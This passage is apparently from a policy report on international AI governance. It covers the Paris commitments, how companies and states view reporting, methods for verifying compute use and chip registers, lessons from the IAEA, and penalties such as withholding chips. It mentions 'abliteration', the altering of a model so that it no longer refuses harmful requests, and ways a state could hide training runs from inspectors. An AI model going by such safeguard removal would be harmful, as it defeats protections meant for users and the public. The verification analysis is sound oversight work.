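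Developers commit to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them room to refuse. They also commit to being able to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. This would help an emergency team, since someone at the company would have a tested way to turn the model off, but it cannot cover copies that other people have downloaded.

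Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. They also recognise that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. Settling this would help a pool recover its costs.

The text is weaker on reporting. The signatories commit in general terms to information sharing and early warning, and call rapid alert systems essential. But for serious cyber and control incidents, they only "recognize the value" of aligning definitions and sharing information promptly. The text sets no deadline for reports and names no body to receive them. It doesn't require anyone to declare training runs, chips or model weights they hold, or to contribute anything to a pool.

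The nine governments that signed are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The United States, China, Germany and India did not sign, and only three of the EU's 27 members did. The companies that signed are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia or xAI.

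A company that did not sign the Paris document may have objected to the text, or it may not have been in Paris. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris document and the White House accord, while Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the accord. An international arrangement built on the Paris group would therefore begin without several of the companies that own the most compute.

### What frontier developers want

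Altman and Amodei both told the Council that companies could not manage the risks alone. Altman added that competing countries had cooperated over powerful technologies before and should do so again. Amodei also wanted narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

Amodei had asked for much stronger powers at home. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes Amodei's June proposal for compulsory outside testing of models above a compute threshold. Assessors would examine the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Governments could block or reverse a release if the assessors found an unacceptable risk. The proposal goes beyond mandatory reporting and would apply to Anthropic's own models.

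Their companies have commercial reasons to support common tests and incident reports. One test that many countries accept is cheaper than a different test for each country. A company that voluntarily discloses an incident takes the bad publicity alone, whereas a general duty to report would expose its competitors' failures too. OpenAI has had a lot of this publicity since July, so it would gain from a rule that made every company disclose.

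Companies have less to gain from declaring training runs. A filing before a run could reveal the size and timing of the next model, and any leak would help competitors. The companies would also have to trust foreign officials with that information. These risks may explain why the executives' requests covered only tests and incidents.

Under a pool, the same companies would be asked to release engineers and provide access to their best defensive models. They might still favour it, because governments could otherwise respond to a bad incident with a hurried law or a shutdown order. Altman's proposed secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts would be an easy first step, as would an agreed telephone number at each company.

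The CEOs of OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to slow down when safety required it. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that both companies had released new models in the week after calling for the industry to pace itself. This shows why other governments would want information they can obtain without relying on a company's judgment, though it doesn't prove the promise was insincere, since the models may have been safe enough to release.

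### Open-weight developers, chip makers and cloud companies

Delangue suggested more intrusive disclosure than the other two executives did. He wanted mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the records of each step an agent takes, so that others could learn from attacks like the one on his company. He told the Council that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else.

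This also fits Hugging Face's business, which depends on people sharing models and data. Requiring traces would burden a closed developer more than a company that already works in public. Some traces would contain customers' secrets or instructions for an attack, so a secretariat would have to edit the traces before releasing any.

Open-weight developers can report their own training runs and warn others before a release, but they often can't see what happens to a model after someone downloads it, so they couldn't meet a duty to report every incident involving it. They could accept a duty limited to incidents on their own machines and those that users report to them. They would probably prefer a shared pool of emergency capacity to mandatory reporting, because defenders can run open models without waiting for a company's approval, as Hugging Face did in July.

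The Paris text is meant to accommodate supporters of open-weight development. Developers who signed it acknowledge the danger of abliteration, which means altering a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but they also say the benefits of open-weight development should continue.

Chip makers and cloud companies took little part in these discussions as suppliers of compute. Of the largest cloud companies, only Microsoft signed in Paris, and no chip maker did. These companies' interests have to be inferred from what the designs would require of them.

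A chip register would require Nvidia and its competitors to report who bought their chips. They already keep sales records, so the extra paperwork would be modest, but some buyers might switch to a supplier that doesn't have to report. Cloud companies would face a similar risk if they had to report their customers' largest training runs. Chipmakers and cloud companies would resist less if every important supplier had to report too.

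A pool could be profitable for cloud companies. It would buy or rent chips, and in the earlier example it would pay these companies double the normal price for chips they gave up in an emergency. They would want legal protection from customers whose work was stopped, and a firm limit on how often the pool could take chips.

### Independent researchers

Bengio's requests at the Council came closest to a full reporting regime. He wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them, so that governments could compare events in different countries. The licensing he called for would go further by letting governments refuse permission. In an October 2026 letter, researchers asked for both reporting and emergency response.

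Researchers outside the companies would benefit from almost any disclosure, because they now depend on developers for evidence. Some would also be paid as evaluators or members of a response team. This gives them an interest in new institutions, although it is small compared with what developers stand to gain or lose. An institution's founders could reduce this conflict of interest by requiring researchers to declare who pays them and by rotating contracts among several groups.

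### Do large developers back reporting to burden smaller ones?

Critics of AI regulation often suspect that large companies ask for rules because smaller competitors cannot afford to follow them. Economists call it regulatory capture when companies shape rules in their own interest. The suspicion is reasonable, because OpenAI and Anthropic already have lawyers, security staff and test results that a new company would have to pay for.

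How much the charge matters for declarations depends on the threshold. Suppose each declaration costs a developer $1 million in staff and legal time, which is probably too high. At the earlier assumptions of 40% utilisation and $2 per H100 per hour, the burden would be:

| Size of run | Computing cost | Declaration as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $139 million | 0.7% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $13.9 million | 7% |
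| 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.4 million | 72% |

The fee would hardly affect who could compete if the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, because any developer training at that scale has already spent a great deal on chips, but it would be a serious barrier at 10²⁴. If the members later lower the threshold to keep up with better algorithms, they should also shorten the form for smaller runs.

Large developers could gain more from writing the tests. A standard might require expensive outside evaluators. It might also assume that the developer can monitor every user, which would suit companies that keep their weights private and exclude those that publish them. Governments should therefore include small and open-weight developers in drafting the tests, and pay for some of the evaluations.

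The charge that OpenAI and Anthropic choose rules mainly to hurt smaller competitors fits declarations of training runs less well, because these would reveal most about the companies with the largest clusters. A high-threshold register would be a poor choice for that purpose, and neither Altman nor Amodei is reported to have asked the Council for one.

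## Whether reports and pledges can be checked

A government reading a rival's declaration worries that the declared training run may not have happened as described, or that there may have been another run nobody declared. It can check the declared run by examining a known site whose operator has agreed to answer questions, but to find an undeclared run it would have to search everywhere else. A developer could prove every figure in its declaration while running a second cluster in another city.

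Two surveys cover most of the methods. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware-based methods as deployable now, near-term (needing more engineering but no new science), in need of research, or speculative. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, estimated how long each method would take to develop, assuming that the cheater would be a state willing to spend billions of dollars. Both surveys offer informed judgements drawn mainly from published work, not the results of trials.

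| Method | What it observes | What else it may reveal | Ansari's rating | Scher and Thiergart's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Who owns each advanced chip, and where it is | The size and layout of a country's AI industry | Near-term | Under 1 year |
| Satellite and power data | Large buildings, cooling equipment, electricity use | Outages and spare capacity | Deployable for rough detection | Under 1 year |
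| Data-centre logs | Which jobs used how many chips, and when | Customers, schedules, bottlenecks | Deployable | Under 1 year |
| Network monitoring and limits | How much data passes between groups of chips | How the cluster is organised | Near-term with external equipment | Under 1 year |
| Partial re-computation | Whether recorded training steps give the recorded result | Code, data and weights, if the site leaks | Needs research | 1–5 years |
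| On-chip attestation | What a chip has run, how much, or where | Very little, if the design works | Mostly needs research | 1–5 years, depending on the design |
| Inspection | Chips, cables and records on site | Anything an inspector can see | Deployable | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost anything that staff know | Unrelated secrets | Not rated | Under 1 year |

Most of the verification methods that are ready to use require operators to admit inspectors or share their records, while the methods that would reveal the least information about their operations are still years away. Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments can often make up for missing technology by granting more access.

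That helps to explain why recent writers disagree about whether the tools for verification are ready. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* relies on inspectors who can examine individual computing jobs. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, thinks the technical tools are not ready, in an overview titled *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*. In David's view, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, with inspectors and satellites confirming the shutdown, and better tools would allow the data centres to be turned back on.

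*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, lists the amount, use and location of compute, the origin of training data, and compliance with safety tests as things that verifiers could check now or soon. The compute items are consistent with the two surveys. The training data item looks optimistic, because the main way to confirm the data's origin without trusting the developer is partial re-computation.

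### Checking a declared run

In the earlier example, a company's hardware could have done three and a half times the work the company declared, so the secretariat asked for the cluster's job records. Cloud companies record how many chips a job used and for how long, how much power it drew, and how much data the chips exchanged. But each provider's records cover only its own machines, so they leave out chips that a developer owns. Operators also write their own logs, so an inspector needs independent evidence to compare them with.

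Software can help to sort the jobs. Ansari cites classifiers that used signs such as power use and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, ten of which are training runs. If the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it will flag nine or ten real training runs and about 50 other jobs. Most flagged jobs would not be training runs, so a flag justifies further questions but not an accusation. The 95% figure also comes from cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on operators who want to mislead them.

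To make such readings more reliable, Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector read the code once while measuring the chips' power use, which would give a baseline for approved work. After that, the inspector would need only the power readings until they drifted from the baseline or the operator changed its software.

With limited staff, inspectors could rank jobs by compute and audit the largest, as AI Frontiers proposes. A developer might split a large job into smaller ones to stay below a threshold, but Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could probably detect this. Detection is harder when the parts run at different companies, because each company sees only its own share. That is another reason for every provider to report to the same secretariat.

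Even when companies report honestly, their declared totals will not exactly match the number of operations their chips perform. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP might take 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If the secretariat allows for this gap, companies could hide undeclared work in it, but if it doesn't, it will accuse honest companies.

Partial re-computation tests the training record itself. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and keeps the data, settings and random numbers it used in between. An inspector picks a few intervals, repeats the computation from the saved weights and compares the result with the next saved weights. If they match, the recorded work does produce the recorded model.

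Checking only a sample of training steps reduces the computation an audit needs. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which covers training that a customer has paid another firm to do, estimates that checking ten steps of a 200-step run would take about 3,080 GPU-seconds, compared with 63,300 for all 200. The estimate combines measurements on a small model of 1.5 billion parameters with a model of how much computation audits need. Most of the 3,080 GPU-seconds would go to cryptographic proofs, which don't yet cover the whole computation.

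A small random sample is more likely to catch a false step when there are many of them. If 20 of the 200 steps were false, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them about 66% of the time. If only one step were false, the chance would be 5%, so an inspector who wanted to catch isolated false steps would have to check a much larger sample.

Finding somewhere to do the work is harder. The inspector's computer needs the developer's weights, code and data, which may be among a country's most valuable secrets. Both sides would have to trust the same data centre not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart think could require new hardware. A successful test also would not show what the developer did elsewhere.

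With on-chip attestation, each chip would use a secret key built into its circuits to sign a record of what it had run. An inspector who trusted the key would not need to see any code or weights. Nvidia's H100 already has some of the parts, including a protected processing area and counters for the operations it performs. But Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner, and Ansari reports that the protected area does not yet work across several GPUs, while a frontier run uses thousands.

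Ansari argues that such chips don't have to be tamper-proof. Cheating should cost companies more than complying, and tampering by states with specialist laboratories should leave evidence that inspectors can find later. A laboratory might defeat the protection on individual chips, but doing so on thousands would be impractical. A hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacture is more worrying because it would affect every chip in a production run.

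Time is also short. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop these mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread. If work began in January 2027, the chips would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari expects chip manufacturing to stay concentrated enough to impose such designs only until sometime between about 2032 and 2036.

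### Looking for an undeclared run

An undeclared training run could use registered or unregistered chips. For registered chips, limiting network connections is the most promising method that doesn't require access to code. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer text questions send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart would divide a cluster into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. Cameras and visits would confirm that the cabling hadn't changed. The chips could still serve customers, though perhaps not with images or video.

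*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum post, proposes adding devices that record network traffic and re-computing some of a model's answers to confirm that nothing else was leaving with them. It estimates that governments might need about a year to do this. The measures may not stay effective, because researchers are learning to train models with much less communication. Ansari cites start-ups that trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are about a hundredth the size of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples, and it is unclear whether the technique can keep up with frontier models.

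To find unregistered chips, Scher and Thiergart advise tracking chips from the factory instead of hunting for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centres, and most of their electricity goes to computing other than AI. Inspectors would record each new chip's serial number at the plant and later check a random sample at the sites their owners have declared.

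Chips sold before the register began are harder to account for, because there are millions of them and no one kept a central record. Sales records would help, and Nvidia's would matter most, but ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes an unresolved scandal at the company over diverted chips.

The register would also have to show who uses each chip. ChinaTalk estimates that clusters Chinese companies rent abroad, particularly in Southeast Asia, make up a third of the compute that China can use for frontier training. If the United States and China each declared only the chips on its own territory, neither list would include these rented clusters.

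A chip could help confirm its location. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives ten milliseconds after the message was sent must have come from within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method can show that a registered chip is roughly where it should be, if the chip's secret key is safe, but it can't find a chip that is missing from the register.

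Satellites and electricity meters can find big sites. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 100,000 H100 chips would draw about 120 megawatts, roughly what 110,000 American homes use. Smaller sites look much like ordinary data centres or factories, and each year chips do more work for the same electricity. Power readings alone also can't distinguish AI training from other computing, such as climate modelling. Ansari found no published figure for how often such readings would raise false alarms, and thinks regulators need one before relying on the readings.

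Power data are much better at confirming that a data centre is off. Chips can't compute without electricity, so if members agreed to an emergency shutdown, inspectors would only have to check the grid connection and any backup supply, perhaps with thermal images. A shutdown may be the easiest AI pledge to verify, but it would also stop every useful service in the building, so no government would accept it for long.

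People who work on a secret project are another source of evidence. Scher and Thiergart propose promising asylum to whistleblowers, giving them ways to report that a surveillance state can't easily monitor, and letting inspectors interview staff in neutral places. None of this needs new technology, and staff may know about plans and broken promises that no instrument can detect. However, a secretariat can't rely on someone coming forward, and a malicious report may be hard to tell from a true one. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people may need to know about a training run.

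Finished models can also provide evidence. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that developers trained six leading Chinese models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chinese companies could get those chips only by renting or smuggling them. But this evidence comes too late for early warning, because the model already exists.

### How many missing chips would matter

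Suppose a register omits 100,000 H100-class chips. At the earlier assumption of 40% utilisation, they could perform:

100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

They would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At 20% utilisation it would take 58 days.

Estimates of the world's total chips differ so much that it is hard to say what share this would be. Abecassis and colleagues' figures for October 2025 total about 1.4 million H100s across the United States, China and the rest of the G7. In November 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that the rented clusters alone equalled roughly 1.2 million H100s. If those are a third of China's frontier-usable compute, the whole is about 3.6 million, more than 15 times what Abecassis and colleagues gave for China 13 months earlier. Growth is unlikely to explain the whole gap, so the two estimates probably count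 different things.

The world must have more chips than China can use, so 3.6 million is a minimum for the world total. The table shows each gap as a share of that minimum.

| Missing H100-class chips | Share of 3.6 million | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 289 days |
| 54,000 | 1.5% | 54 days |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 29 days |
| 500,000 | 14% | 6 days |

A register of the world's chips could therefore be more than 97% complete and still omit enough chips for a 10²⁶ run every month. The 1.5% in the table is Plan A's estimate of the share that would remain unlocated. Estimates of world production are uncertain by far more than 100,000 chips, so the secretariat could not find a gap of this size by subtracting the registered chips from such an estimate and would have to trace chips individually.

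### What the IAEA learned in Iraq

Until 1991, IAEA inspectors in practice visited only the places that a state had declared, to confirm that no declared nuclear material was missing. In Iraq, they regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre and accounted for the reactor fuel. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not enter. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access.

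In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a remedy, the Model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit places other than those with declared nuclear material, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs to test for traces of uranium. The protocol is voluntary, though more than 140 states have brought it into force.

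An AI agreement that let inspectors only into declared data centres would repeat the IAEA's original mistake. Its founders should include a right to visit other sites from the start, since the IAEA took six years after the discoveries in Iraq to agree on one. They should also require declarations from chip factories, which are the nearest equivalent to centrifuge workshops.

Even then, AI inspectors would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors. Uranium enrichment leaves particles that a swab can pick up long afterwards, but a training run leaves no such residue in a building once the chips and disks are gone. Ansari adds that chips, unlike nuclear material, are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at a border won't pick them up. AI inspectors therefore have to rely more on the chip inventory than nuclear inspectors do on the inventory of nuclear material.

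The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", approximately what a first bomb might need, and aims to detect the loss of that much fresh material within a month. An AI secretariat could set a similar standard for chips. If it set the quantity at 100,000 H100s and wanted to catch a 10²⁶ FLOP training run before it finished, it would have to account for the chips at least every 29 days. For a 10²⁵ FLOP run, it would have less than three days, which no inspection team could manage without automatic monitoring.

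### Assurance and exposure

More access would close many of these gaps, but states have good reasons to refuse it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have used this to explain why arms control is so rare, as Daley recounts in War on the Rocks. A state has to see enough of its rival's activity to be confident that the rival is complying, but the same access may expose weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access reassures one side without endangering the other. Otherwise, the two may keep racing even though both would prefer the limits.

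Some technologies make this easier than others. Daley cites Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, stay in one place and are easy to recognise. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector who wants to know which has to enter a factory full of unrelated trade secrets. Training clusters are in between. They are big and don't move, but the same chips may serve customers, permitted research and an intelligence agency. Someone measuring a training run could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are.

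Governments have failed to agree over small differences in access. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Inspections were important because seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they were also opportunities to spy. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

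Daley accepts that better software lets inspectors ask for less data, because they can learn more from less, but adds that the same software can extract more secrets from whatever they collect. Monthly totals might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and chip shipments, they might show when the next model is due. A government also has to consider what future software could find in records that it hands over today.

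Better analysis therefore reduces both how much data is needed for assurance and how much a state can safely release, so it makes an agreement easier only if the amount needed falls faster. Daley adds that politicians who oppose the agreement can use any remaining doubt to demand still more access, which recreates the problem.

He would design checks that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state see exactly what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of suitably narrow claims, such as that certain chips only run finished models and do no training, or that a company is using the same model that passed a particular test. A yes or no to either reveals very little. But Amodo, which develops such tools, is still asking companies and governments which claims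 they most need to prove, and Daley regards it as conjecture that any of this would work against a state.

Cheaper precautions can limit the exposure in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart advise countries to keep AI data centres away from military installations and other computing, so that inspectors come across fewer unrelated secrets.

Private citizens have less to fear from these checks than governments do. Astral Codex Ten compares the registration and inspection of chip factories, buyers and data centres with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which few people regard as a step towards dictatorship. The comparison is fair as long as inspectors visit only factories and large data centres, but it wouldn't be if algorithms improved so much that inspectors had to check home computers too.

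### Auditing how companies divide their compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute, and that independent auditors check the disclosures, to cover AI research as well as training runs. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly any limit on AI research, other than switching chips off, depends on such disclosures. Otherwise a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored compute.

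The scheme has four steps:

1. The company logs every job, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and who started it. Research jobs also have their code and datasets on record. Jobs that run a finished model have the model's name, the number of tokens and, unless the customer has a no-retention agreement, a transcript.
2. The company converts the chip-hours to a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and estimates how much of its hardware was idle. AI classifiers and human reviewers then separate "capabilities" work, meaning anything that helps to make AI more capable, from the rest.
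3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to come up.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities and 19% to serve customers. After an agreed slowdown, it would use 20% for capabilities and 51% to serve customers. The company would therefore keep earning money from its chips, which makes the scheme easier to accept than a shutdown.

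The random sample in the third step takes little effort and is a fairly strong check. If a tenth of the compute outside the capabilities category was actually used for capabilities work, 30 draws would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. If the share was 2%, the chance would be 45%. Someone would still have to recognise the project as capabilities work from its description.

Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. This figure is an estimate for a proposed scheme, not a measured error rate. It can hold only if auditors know about all the compute a company uses, including any outside its own log, the log is accurate, and reviewers can tell capabilities work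 from other research. Dean and Larsen say they can't define capabilities work precisely. They worry most about compute outside the log and misclassified research, both of which can distort the figures without anyone deliberately lying.

In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress in AI, by a year. If the audit's error is 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%. That is well over the cap but still far below 66%, so the audit would confirm a large cut but not compliance with the cap.

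With the same error, the scheme couldn't rule out a secret training run. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 48 days. The scheme would complement a chip register and run declarations but couldn't replace them. A foreign government would also want a say in choosing the auditor.

### Checking an emergency pool

An emergency pool is much easier to verify than a reporting regime, because a member has to show what it has ready instead of proving that it has hidden nothing. Most of the evidence also isn't very secret. An auditor can call an engineer or check a bank balance without learning how anyone trains a model.

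| Commitment | How to test it | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Technical responders | Call the roster unannounced, and count who is available and how soon | Whether employers will release them when they are under attack too |
| Compute | Start a standard job on the promised chips at a random time | Whether the chips will be free when everyone wants them |
| Defensive models | Have responders log in and repair a test system | Whether the developer or its government will cut off access |
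| Money | Check that the contribution has reached the pool's account | Whether members will refill it |
| Legal permission | Order a provider to isolate a dummy server | Whether officials will do the same to an important company |

Other emergency networks already work like this. INSARAG, the United Nations network for urban search and rescue, sends experts from other countries to assess rescue teams in a simulated disaster, which lasts about 36 hours for the largest teams. Teams must requalify every five years. The Cyber Europe exercise described earlier similarly tested the procedure for requesting support from the EU's Cybersecurity Reserve.

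Test activations would cost little. If cloud providers charged the $4 per chip-hour assumed earlier, borrowing 10,000 chips for two hours would cost $80,000. Four tests a year would cost $320,000, plus any compensation for customers whose work was interrupted. The tests would also reveal practical problems that an audit of contracts can't, such as software that won't install or a duty officer whose phone number has changed.

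If a member passed all twelve surprise tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even that estimate assumes that emergencies resemble tests. An attacker could also use the results to see which members were slow to respond, so the secretariat should keep the details confidential.

No test can show how a government will behave when helping others means giving up something it needs. In late February 2020 Italy asked for face masks through the EU's Civil Protection Mechanism, a mutual aid arrangement that members had used and rehearsed for years. At first no other member offered any. In early March France and Germany restricted exports of protective equipment because they expected to need it themselves. An exercise the year before would probably have gone well, since no member would have been short of masks.

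An AI emergency could put members in the same position if an attack hit all their hospitals at once. The pool would depend less on goodwill if it already held money, models and chips. But it can't secure permission to disconnect a server in advance, because a host government can still refuse during the emergency.

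## What happens when a member breaks the rules

An international secretariat has no police. If a member breaks the agreement, the secretariat can publish the fact, withhold whatever it provides to members, or ask other governments to impose a penalty. All three work only if the member wants something that the secretariat or other governments can deny it.

### Matching the response to the breach

Penalties should rise with the seriousness of the breach. If every breach ended a country's chip imports, a government that had missed a deadline would have little more to lose by lying.

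| Breach | Innocent explanation | First response | If it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late report | Poor administration | A reminder, then a daily fine on the company | Treat the training run as undeclared |
| False report | A bad estimate | A correction, with the job records | Fine the company, inspect its other sites and stop sharing other members' declarations |
| Refused inspection | Unrelated military secrets | An offer of narrower access, with a deadline | Assume a breach and stop chip shipments |
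| Unpaid contribution | A budget crisis | A payment plan | Suspend the member's vote |
| Refusal to act when the pool calls | An emergency of its own | Written reasons by a deadline | Charge the member for the extra damage and deny it help |

A late report is more serious here than under most treaties. The 20,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples passes 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks, so a declaration that arrives two weeks late may describe a model that has already been trained.

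A refused inspection is the hardest violation to judge, because a government would keep inspectors out whether it was hiding a compute cluster or an unrelated weapons project. Unpaid dues are the easiest to judge. Under the UN Charter, a country already loses its vote in the General Assembly once it owes two years' contributions, unless it fell behind for reasons beyond its control.

### Belfield's plan to withhold chips

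The most developed idea for a penalty uses the chips themselves. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions and makes access to advanced chips the main reason to take part in them:

1. **Domestic regulation.** Companies would notify their government before a frontier training run. Later they might have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually get permission. The rules would also cover security, data-centre use and safety tests before release.
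2. **An International AI Agency.** It would set common standards, check that countries apply them, and help to spread the benefits of AI. It would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, and inspections would come last.
3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant.
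4. **A US-led partnership.** Allied governments and companies would train frontier models together at heavily guarded sites, starting with a pilot project that could later absorb its competitors.

Under the third institution, members would refuse to export chips to states that the agency had not certified. Belfield takes this penalty from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which stops its parties from exporting nuclear material to states without IAEA safeguards. Members would start refusing exports only after they had set up a chip register, then audited it at random, then required security features on the chips. A government could use the same threat at home, by not letting a company that broke the rules build up a large stock of chips.

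Denying a state new chips punishes it slowly, because it keeps the ones it already has. Belfield points out that chips go out of date within a few years, so no state can stay at the frontier with old ones. But a state with 100,000 H100s could still complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run every month while it fell behind. Belfield also describes chips that need regular signed permission to keep working, which would make the penalty immediate. According to the timetable Ansari cites, such chips would not be in wide use before 2032.

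The plan depends heavily on how few companies make the chips. Many steps in the supply chain have one to three suppliers, while each item on the nuclear exporters' control list has six to 59. The key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a few governments could run the scheme. But it couldn't easily punish those governments, least of all the United States, where Nvidia designs the chips. It would work best against rich importers with few rules of their own. Belfield mentions that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it.

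He also acknowledges that the scheme would encourage smuggling, research into training with fewer chips, and new chip industries outside the agreement. It could look like the NPT, which divides states into those allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not. He thinks the agency would probably start with American allies and without China.

### Whether China could do without the chips

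Belfield wrote in 2024 that China was years or even decades away from independence in chips. By late 2026, China was making AI chips in large numbers but still struggled with some of the parts.

Memory is the clearest bottleneck. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips so that data moves faster. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), no Chinese manufacturer can yet produce it in volume, and the United States bars the three big foreign suppliers from selling it to China. CXMT, the largest Chinese maker of working memory, is reportedly in early trial production. Huawei designs its own version but doesn't disclose who makes it.

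Huawei is still moving quickly. It has brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, and plans clusters of up to 100,000 chips to make up for the weakness of each chip. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* also reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 current-generation chips in Inner Mongolia. Huawei claims to have deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes", machines that each combine many chips, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). Chinese laboratories still rely largely on Nvidia chips to train models, and DeepSeek wants to use the Inner Mongolia site to run them.

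A data centre built to run models could be turned to training, though perhaps not efficiently. Suppose each of DeepSeek's 160,000 chips did half the work of an H100. At 40% utilisation, the time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP would be:

10²⁶ ÷ (160,000 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 3.1 million seconds, or 36 days

So export controls can keep China behind the frontier, but they can't keep it below the thresholds in current laws.

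A more basic difficulty is that the United States already denies China the best chips, so other countries can't threaten to start. As Belfield points out, his agreement would instead offer China relaxed controls in return for certification. That offer loses value as Chinese chips improve. Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that domestic companies will have 86% of China's AI chip market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025, though Huawei admits that its production capacity is limited.

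Exports of Chinese chips would do more damage to the scheme. The Straits Times reports that Huawei is exploring sales to Malaysia and Egypt. Once a country that loses certification can buy adequate chips from China, the penalty becomes an inconvenience. In 2026 China's memory shortage probably leaves it too few chips to supply such countries, so the threat of losing certification still works against most importers, though it might not by 2030.

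### Enforcing the rules through trade

A penalty based on markets would outlast the chip bottleneck. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries. National regulators would deal with the companies, and the organisation would check that the regulators did their job. This suits countries that don't want foreign inspectors inside their laboratories. A country without the expertise to monitor companies could ask the organisation to do it. Belfield's agency would instead look at individual companies and data centres itself.

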